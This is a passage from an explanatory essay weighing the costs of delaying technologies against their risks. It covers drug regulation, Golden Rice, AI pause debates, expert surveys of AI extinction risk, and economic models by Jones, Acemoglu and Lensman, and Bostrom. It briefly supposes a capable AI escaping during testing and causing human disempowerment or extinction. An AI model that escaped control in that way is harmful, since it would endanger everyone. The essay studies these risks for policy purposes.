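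Peltzman's method depends on the prediction, as the German study depends on its model of a country that kept its reactors. Later researchers objected that the supply of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and that it also fell in countries whose laws had not changed in the same way. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, or the thalidomide disaster may have made companies everywhere more careful. Some researchers therefore compared the United States with Britain, since a cause that affected both countries cannot explain the difference between them. They still attributed part of the American decline to regulation, but a smaller part than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

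The number of drugs the law kept off the market is also a poor measure of how much health patients lost. If the law mainly stopped drugs that did nothing, patients lost very little. How strict drug approval should be is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one weighs approving a bad drug against delaying or refusing a good one.

### How estimates go wrong

Estimates often grow as people repeat them. The Genetic Literacy Project (2014) ran a summary of the Golden Rice study under a headline about 1.4 million lives, but the study had counted life-years. Each year, vitamin A deficiency caused about 71,600 child deaths in India and the loss of 2.3 million life-years, or roughly 32 life-years for each death. At that rate, 1.4 million life-years correspond to about 44,000 deaths, so the headline figure was about 32 times too high.

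Another mistake is to blame a delay for the whole problem instead of the part that the technology would have solved. The Project Syndicate column *A Golden Rice Opportunity* noted that about eight million children had died from vitamin A deficiency during twelve years of delay, and asked whether opponents of the crop were partly responsible. But on Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic assumptions, the rice would have removed only about 9 per cent of India's burden from the deficiency. If the same share applied to deaths worldwide, the rice would have saved about 700,000 of the eight million. Even this is probably too high, since rice was not the staple food of many of the children.

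People also blame regulation for slowness that has several causes. A Scientific American opinion piece, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, claimed that the crop had been ready except for approval. Even after approval, farmers would still have had to choose the seed, and parents would have had to accept yellow rice. Wesseler and Zilberman themselves assume that the rice would have spread gradually, and they budget about $15.6 million for a publicity campaign. If people adopt a technology just as slowly in a place without the rule, the rule is probably not the main cause.

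Estimates of forgone benefits can easily leave out the chance of success, because people tend to treat a promised benefit as a certain one. Researchers were promising electricity from nuclear fusion decades ago, but a worldwide ban in 1970 would not have deprived anyone of fusion power by 2000. Developers' forecasts are a poor source for the chance of success. A better estimate comes from taking all the technologies that had reached the same stage by some earlier date, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many later delivered what their supporters had promised.

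People on each side of a dispute tend to count only the deaths that help their case. Someone who wants a drug approved sooner counts the patients who died waiting and ignores those whom a bad drug would have killed. Opponents of nuclear power count accidents but not the deaths caused by smoke from the coal plants that replace reactors. Jarvis and colleagues report that 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in 2015, and suggest that one reason is that deaths from coal smoke, unlike nuclear accidents, can't be traced to a particular plant. An honest estimate counts both kinds of death in the same unit and over the same years.

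### Astronomical Waste

The examples above concern losses to patients, children and people living near power plants. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) considered a much larger loss, the lives humanity forgoes by being slow to settle other star systems. The number of those lives matters only if people who never come to exist count as a loss, as they do on an impersonal view.

In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in colonising it would then forgo about that many lives, or more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) per second. If advanced civilisations could run human minds on computers, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second. These figures assume technology that nobody has built,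 but the argument depends only on the number being very large.

Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity's future could be very long. If it would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. Extinction loses all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is also worth 1 per cent. As the future could be longer than a billion years, he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs a delay of over ten million years. The delays that people can cause or prevent last years or decades, so they are trivial by comparison.

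According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom's title referred to the cost of expanding into space late, but the many writers who have since used the phrase usually mean the cost of never expanding. Citing the ten trillion lives per second as a reason to hurry would therefore be a mistake.

By the same arithmetic, refusal is far worse than delay. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of a century loses one ten-millionth of it, while permanent refusal could lose nearly everything. Bostrom later listed permanent stagnation as a form of existential risk, alongside extinction. Goff (2025) summarises it as a civilisation that lasts a long time but whose technology stays far below what is possible. Refusing one technology causes permanent stagnation only if there is no other way to reach the same goals. Giving up every form of advanced AI for good might therefore cause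 it, though giving up self-spreading vaccines would not.

How much worse refusal is than delay depends heavily on the discount rate. In the Golden Rice study, which used a rate of 3 per cent, a ten-year delay cost about a quarter as much as permanent refusal would have. Without discounting, a ten-year delay forgoes only one part in a hundred million of a benefit that lasts a billion years. Bostrom's argument still holds with a little discounting, but at 3 per cent a year, anything that happens a thousand years from now is practically worthless. Economists have reasons for discounting money, such as the interest it could earn, but it is harder to explain why a child's life should count for less because the child will be born later.

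People who reject the impersonal view get a different answer. Bostrom pointed out that on a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each person then alive, a harm in the same range as poverty and disease. If a new technology might greatly extend the lives of people already alive, they also have a reason to want it soon, because they could die of old age before it arrives. Bostrom (2026) later modelled this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found that existing people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe.

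### Whether a pause in AI would become permanent

If refusal is so much worse than delay, the chance that a delay becomes a refusal can matter more than the length of the delay. Some opponents of a pause in AI argue that this chance is high. Investors pay for chips, data centres and research teams because they expect better models. If governments forbid those models, investors will put their money elsewhere and the teams will break up, leaving fewer people with a reason to press for an end to the pause. Meanwhile, the agencies that enforce the pause will gain staff and allies. Opponents often cite the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which governments may never lift.

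In the drug example, a temporary moratorium led to 12,000 deaths, and refusal for fifty years led to 150,000. If the moratorium has a one in ten chance of lasting fifty years, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 12,000 + 0.1 × 150,000, or 25,800, more than double the number if it were certain to be temporary.

There are several reasons to doubt that a pause on more capable AI models would become permanent. Human cloning has few potential customers, so hardly anyone campaigns to lift the ban, whereas many businesses and governments want better AI. During a pause, AI companies could keep earning money from existing models and employing engineers, and published research would remain available. If investors left, they could return once governments allowed the work again, though the lost momentum might add several years to the delay.

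Some supporters of an early pause add that it would make later pauses easier. This helps their case if the later pauses are justified, but it gives opponents some reason to fear that pausing would become a habit.

Nuclear power provides some evidence for both sides. Germany agreed around 2000 to close all its reactors by 2022, later extended some into the 2030s, and returned to the 2022 date after Fukushima. South Korea also planned a phase-out, but Deschenes reported in 2022 that the country had put it on hold. Governments can evidently reverse such decisions in either direction. But these decisions concerned reactors that were still running, and keeping a reactor open is much easier than building one. Germany commissioned its last new reactor in 1989. The fear of lost momentum is therefore more plausible for a pause that closes laboratories and scatters their staff than for one that stops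 only the largest training runs.

The argument also depends on what "permanent" means. On the impersonal view, a 300-year ban would still be a delay, and the world would lose very little by it. Only a ban that lasted more or less forever would be about as bad as extinction. If a pause lowered the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would be worthwhile unless it had more than about a 5 per cent chance of becoming such a ban. It is hard to see how any government could enforce a rule for millions of years, although a worldwide authority with very good surveillance might come closest.

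For people alive today, a sixty-year ban is nearly the same as refusal, because most of them would die before it ended. The lost-momentum argument is therefore much stronger on a person-affecting view, since a pause doesn't have to be permanent to deny the technology's benefits to the people waiting for them.

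## Weighing risk against benefit under a stated rule

To weigh the harm from delaying a technology against its danger, decision-makers need an estimate of the danger and a rule for comparing the two. Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the risk of reactor accidents from past ones. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers ask people for their best guess of its likelihood. Several groups have done this for extinction caused by AI.

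### Asking experts about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest answers, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

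The Forecasting Research Institute questions subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which members of both groups tried to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer panel considered a slow and a rapid scenario for 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario and matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

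| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 0.4% |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
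| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The two figures of 10 per cent don't confirm each other, because they are for different outcomes. A lower threshold of harm can also produce much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. They could count a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a catastrophe has to kill roughly 800 million people, and its median expert gave that a 1 per cent chance by 2030 even with rapid progress.

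Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts got a median of 5 per cent for its usual question and 10 per cent for a version about the disaster resulting from humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so the second median should not be higher than the first, even though different people answered the two versions.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 survey about extinction from any cause. The median estimate was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "one chance in X". People asked for a percentage are unlikely to write a number as small as 0.000007.

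This result supports the critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, who object that the wording of AI Impacts' question makes extinction seem plausible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that people have misunderstood the survey and underrated its method. Most of the groups AI Impacts compared in 2023 responded at similar rates, which is some evidence against bias in who takes part but doesn't answer the objection about wording.

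The choice of respondents can affect the answer as much as the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580. It probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because it took names from journals and conferences where those companies now publish less. Some people from those companies are very worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google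 DeepMind, put the chance at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But both men chose to speak out, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues.

The superforecasters' low estimates are not conclusive either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests. Their estimates of danger could still be right. But the 2026 panel's estimate for 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so anyone who expects faster progress than the forecasters do should probably also expect more danger.

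These numbers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, and they can be used to test whether a decision would be the same at 0.4 per cent as at 10 per cent. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the numbers are too rough to show that the danger doubled too.

They also don't show how much a particular decision would change the risk, which is what a government needs to know. The closest they come is the gap between 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress. But a pause would not necessarily lower the risk by eight percentage points, because AI progress could be slow for reasons unrelated to policy, and a pause might only postpone the danger.

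### Expected utility

The standard rule in economics is to multiply the value, or utility, of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Utility usually rises more slowly than income, because an extra $10,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A number called risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the rule to an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that it runs. (The figures here come from his working paper, and the journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in 2024.) Typical American figures for the value of a life imply that one year of it is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Society should keep running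 the AI as long as

v ≤ g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10 and v starts at 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption is worth the same, v rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years. Over that time the risk adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. In this case v reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher than today's, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent.

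If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. Since v is already 6, society should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, so how sharply the answer changes with the risk is more informative than any single answer.

He also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, assuming that 1 per cent of people die each year without it.

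| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Unlimited consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because utility has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, a year at today's standard of living has a utility of 6 and a year of unlimited consumption has a utility of 7, so a person should accept at most a one in seven chance of losing everything to gain unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth would eventually have brought much of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to about 7 per cent.

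Extra years of life count for more because each one adds at least another 6 units of utility. On Jones's assumptions, an effective discount rate of 1 per cent and a death rate of 1 per cent make a person's future worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at today's standard of living. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 per cent chance of extinction would reduce the 67 years to 50, so any smaller risk is worth taking for the longer life alone. In this calculation, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a large enough reduction in the risk of one can offset an increase in the risk of the other.

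Suppose the AI researchers' median of 10 per cent referred entirely to extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the rule would then forbid an AI that only makes people richer but allow one that also halves the death rate. At the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent, it would allow both. People who use the rule to justify a 10 per cent risk therefore have to show that AI would greatly reduce deaths and that safer routes, such as specialised systems for drug discovery, would not.

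The calculation compares using the AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk, a possibility his model leaves out. Bostrom's figure is higher still. In his model, people now alive could gain life expectancy from superintelligence even at a 97 per cent risk of catastrophe, if avoiding catastrophe meant living for many centuries.

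Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. But giving more weight to the future does not always lower the acceptable risk in the model. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 3, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. This increase depends on the assumption that people would never find another way to live longer without AI.

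The rule also hides disagreement between people who would share the same risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, compared with 6 times for the average American. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that person would gain from running the AI, but the average American would lose.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

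Expected utility can also guide spending on safety if AI development goes ahead anyway. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If s is the share of GDP to spend on safety, then

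s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 per cent and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, and s is almost the same.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with widely varying assumptions and a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. He gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. His published chapter of the same title (2025) likewise finds that at least 1 per cent is justified in most scenarios.

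For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The most uncertain number is effectiveness, the share of the danger that spending can remove, so Jones let it vary from zero to 100 per cent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, and safety researchers probably could not use that much well at first. There is therefore a strong reason to find out what works, but a weaker one to spend the full amount immediately.

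### The precautionary principle

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and the estimates for AI are very rough. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions that people have to make before they have good estimates.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Governments still have to decide which measures are worth their cost.

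The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. On a strict reading, they may not start until they have shown the activity is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Permitting Golden Rice may threaten the environment, but banning it threatens children who lack vitamin A. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear answers only because people overlook some risks. They notice vivid dangers and losses more readily than benefits they never received.

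Defenders have mostly replied by narrowing the principle. Sunstein himself accepted a version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. People must lack reliable probabilities, find some outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the chance. He also required the threat to be realistic, so that an imagined disaster could not block everything.

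The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. A healthy person with a comfortable income may care little about becoming richer, but a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a possible cure. The 4.9 per cent and 29 per cent in Jones's results differ for the same reason.

Limiting the principle to irreversible harm doesn't remove Sunstein's objection, because the death of a patient waiting for a drug is also irreversible. The principle has to be limited by the scale of harm, for example to harms from which a society could not recover. Even then, proceeding and pausing may both carry a catastrophic risk, for example if a pause in AI delayed a defence against engineered plagues.

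Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) treats every version of the principle as a combination of a level of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Steel requires consistency, meaning that the same level of harm and standard of evidence must not also count against the precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel favors the least costly.

Suppose a government closes its reactors because plausible evidence suggests they could cause thousands of deaths. If coal plants replace them, equally plausible evidence counts against the closures, so the closures fail the test. Adding better backup cooling to the reactors would pass. A halt on the largest AI training runs would also pass, unless comparable evidence suggested that the halt itself would lead to catastrophe. Permanent surveillance of every computer might fail, because a government could use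 it to impose a lasting tyranny.

Steel's approach still leaves people to decide how strong the evidence must be. If speculation is enough, they can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any precaution, but if they demand proof, they may get it too late. They must, however, apply the same standard to the harms of the technology and the harms of the precaution, so a campaigner cannot rely on speculation about AI and then demand proof that a pause would do harm.

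### False approval and false refusal

Drug regulators face a similar choice with much better data. A stricter standard leads them to approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones.

Suppose a clinical trial produces a score that averages 0 for useless drugs and 2.8 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If half of all drugs are good, the passing score that does the least harm is

passing score = 1.4 + ln(K) / 2.8

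where K is the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of refusing a good one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the passing score is 1.4, and the regulator approves 8 per cent of useless drugs and refuses 8 per cent of good ones. If a false refusal is five times as harmful, the passing score falls to about 0.8. The regulator then approves 20 per cent of useless drugs and refuses only 2 per cent of good ones.

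American regulators usually apply a standard that would let through 2.5 per cent of useless drugs. In one example, that is about right if a false approval does five times as much harm as a false refusal. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined when this standard is right. They used a Bayesian method, which combines the trial result with the chance, judged before the trial, that the drug works. They estimated the harm of each kind of mistake from data on death and disability.

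The right standard depended heavily on how deadly the untreated disease was. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that regulators should tolerate a false-approval rate of about 24 to 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate was about 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The usual 2.5 per cent was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Regulators are already somewhat flexible about drugs for serious diseases.

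For AI, leaving the disease untreated corresponds to living without the benefits of more advanced systems. If most people live long and fairly healthy lives, a society can justify a strict standard. A dying patient might reasonably want a lenient one, but a regulator can't give that patient access to superintelligence without exposing everyone else to its risks.

The comparison with drugs also fails because regulators judge many drugs, so they can tolerate a few mistakes, and they can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. Neither is possible if a false approval leads to extinction. If K were a million in the example above, the passing score would be 6.3, and the regulator would reject more than 99.9 per cent of good drugs. When one mistake is that much worse than the other, changing the passing score helps little. The regulator needs a test that distinguishes safe systems from dangerous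 ones much more reliably, and nobody yet knows how often existing AI safety tests would pass a dangerous system.

### Rules chosen for their answers

People can apply any of these rules without asking those who would bear the consequences. They can also choose a rule because it gives the answer they wanted. The table shows how both problems apply to advanced AI.

| Rule | Verdict on advanced AI | Whose consent it ignores | Sign that someone chose it for its answer |
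|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Go ahead if the risk is below about 2–5% for wealth alone, or 25–30% if AI halves death rates (risk aversion of 2 or 3) | People who are more cautious than the average but face the same risk | No reason given for the level of risk aversion, or a promised cut in deaths without evidence |
| Strong precaution | Forbid it, though a consistent reading also forbids a pause that costs lives | Patients who would accept the risk for a cure | Only the harms of going ahead count |
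| Precaution limited to catastrophe | Hold back the dangerous route by the least costly means that works | People who would die before the pause ended | A stricter standard of evidence for one side's catastrophe |
| Error balancing | Be strict if life without AI is good, lenient if it is very bad | Healthy people who bear the risk and need no cure | Only the best-off or only the worst-off people represent life without AI |

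Supporters of a rule can test it by applying it to a technology about which they have the opposite instinct. Someone who accepts a one in three risk from AI on the basis of logarithmic utility should accept the same risk from research on dangerous viruses, if it promised the same growth. Likewise, someone who demands proof of safety from AI companies should say whether the developers of Golden Rice should have had to meet that standard too. A supporter who wants an exception should give a reason that would also apply to other technologies.

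Rejecting a rule because of its results is sometimes reasonable. Under logarithmic utility, for example, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones found that conclusion unappealing and noted that economists mostly assume higher risk aversion anyway. Rejecting a rule for its results is more suspicious when the person changing it stands to gain from the new answer. A government can make such self-interested changes harder by publishing its rule, level of risk aversion and standard of evidence before it commissions the risk estimate.

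## Calculating whether waiting pays

Jones's calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting. Waiting postpones the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it brings some other advantage. In the meantime, people may find out whether the technology is dangerous, or they may make it safer.

### Option value

Two papers from 1974 show that even someone with no aversion to risk has a reason to wait for more information before making an irreversible decision, because waiting keeps the choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry, shows that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will choose irreversible projects too often.

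Suppose a technology would bring a benefit worth 100 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible harm of 300 instead. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. Waiting one period reduces the benefit by a tenth. If people learn during that period whether the technology is safe, they will go ahead only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81.

If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble a period later, when it is worth only 54. The option value is 27, the difference between 81 and 54, and it comes entirely from being able to act on the news.

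If people could notice the harm early and stop it with a loss of 30, going ahead at once would be worth 87, which is more than waiting would be worth. Waiting is better in the original example only because the harm is irreversible and people learn more over time.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. If research would expose the danger in only half of the cases where it exists, waiting is worth 67.5, still more than 60. Research that would expose it in fewer than about 22 per cent of those cases does not justify the delay. Even perfect knowledge does not justify a delay that reduces the value by more than a third.

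Including option value can also change the decision from "never" to "not yet". If the harm were 1,000 instead of 300, going ahead now would be worth −10. Someone who considered only now or never would refuse the technology permanently and give up an option worth 81. Wesseler and Zilberman's formula for Golden Rice is based on the same reasoning.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea to law. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. A government can also keep its options open by preparing to act quickly, so this need not mean a pause.

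### Why a more powerful technology may deserve slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found conditions under which a technology that promises more should be adopted more slowly. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

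In the model, if a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of striking each year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. With Acemoglu and Lensman's chosen values, the probability starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and add the others as confidence grows.

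They compare two versions of the new technology, in an economy where the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Faster progress can strengthen the case for waiting in two ways. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so a technology that improves faster soon becomes more dangerous to be stuck with. And when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

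The result holds only for later adoption. Under the paper's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But adoption should reach half the sectors after about 48 years for the faster technology and about 35 for the slower one.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting gives up almost nothing at first. If the slower-improving version were twice as productive from the beginning, about a quarter of sectors should adopt it immediately. The second is that harm rises in step with productivity, so the model would not fit a technology that became safer as it improved. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman,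 2024), limits the claim to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity.

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too early, like the developer in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order, but a ban limited to the most dangerous sectors and lifted on a set date could correct it.

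### Learning that requires use

In this model, people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. If people can learn only through use, they learn nothing during a complete halt, and waiting is worth 54 in the earlier example.

A small trial may be better than either a halt or a full launch. Suppose people use the technology at 5 per cent of its full scale for one period, and this reveals whether it is harmful. If the benefit and the harm both shrink with the scale, the trial is worth 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 81, or about 80. That is almost as good as knowing the truth from the start. If the harm shows up only at half scale, the trial's value falls to 70.5. If it shows up only at full scale, the trial is the same as a full launch and is worth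 60.

The calculation changes if a small trial can cause the whole harm, as a single release of a self-spreading virus could. The 5 per cent trial is then worth 0.9 × (5 + 0.9 × 95) − 0.1 × 300, or about 51, which is less than either launching or waiting without learning anything. People would need to learn in some other way, such as by testing a version that cannot spread.

A moratorium should therefore allow the work that would settle the question, as long as any failure would stay contained. This is harder for superintelligence than for a drug. Tests on weaker AI systems do little harm if they go wrong, but they may not show how a much more capable system would behave. Tests on the system itself would be more informative, but also more dangerous if it could escape.

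### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Even if waiting reveals nothing, it may give people time to make the technology safer. Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" examines that case on a person-affecting view.

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while people who forgo superintelligence will still die of other causes, as about 170,000 people do every day. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. She could die on the operating table, but without surgery her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. She might reasonably wait a short time for a better surgeon.

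The simplest model in the paper has no waiting at all. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 per cent a year, and someone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If superintelligence would achieve this, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The threshold is about 97 per cent.

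This figure depends more on the size of the assumed benefit than on anything about AI. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It would be 77 per cent if a tenth of people got the full 1,400 years and everyone else lived as long as before.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is

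t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

If g is 10 per cent, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is about 5.37 × p₀. This exceeds 1 only if the initial risk is above about 19 per cent, so below that level it is better not to wait. At an initial risk of 20 per cent the best wait is about eight months, and at 50 per cent it is a little over nine years.

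The wait always ends when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

How quickly research reduces the risk makes a large difference.

| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
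|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(For the 31 years, Bostrom prints 14.3, which appears to be a slip, since his formula gives 31.)

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough to finish most of the work. If it is very slow, most people would die before the work made much difference. In the model, launching immediately is therefore best when the initial risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year.

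### Discounting, quality of life and caution

These results give a year of life in the 28th century the same weight as one next year. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year makes the benefit much smaller, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. With no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years at an initial risk of 20 per cent, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 50 per cent.

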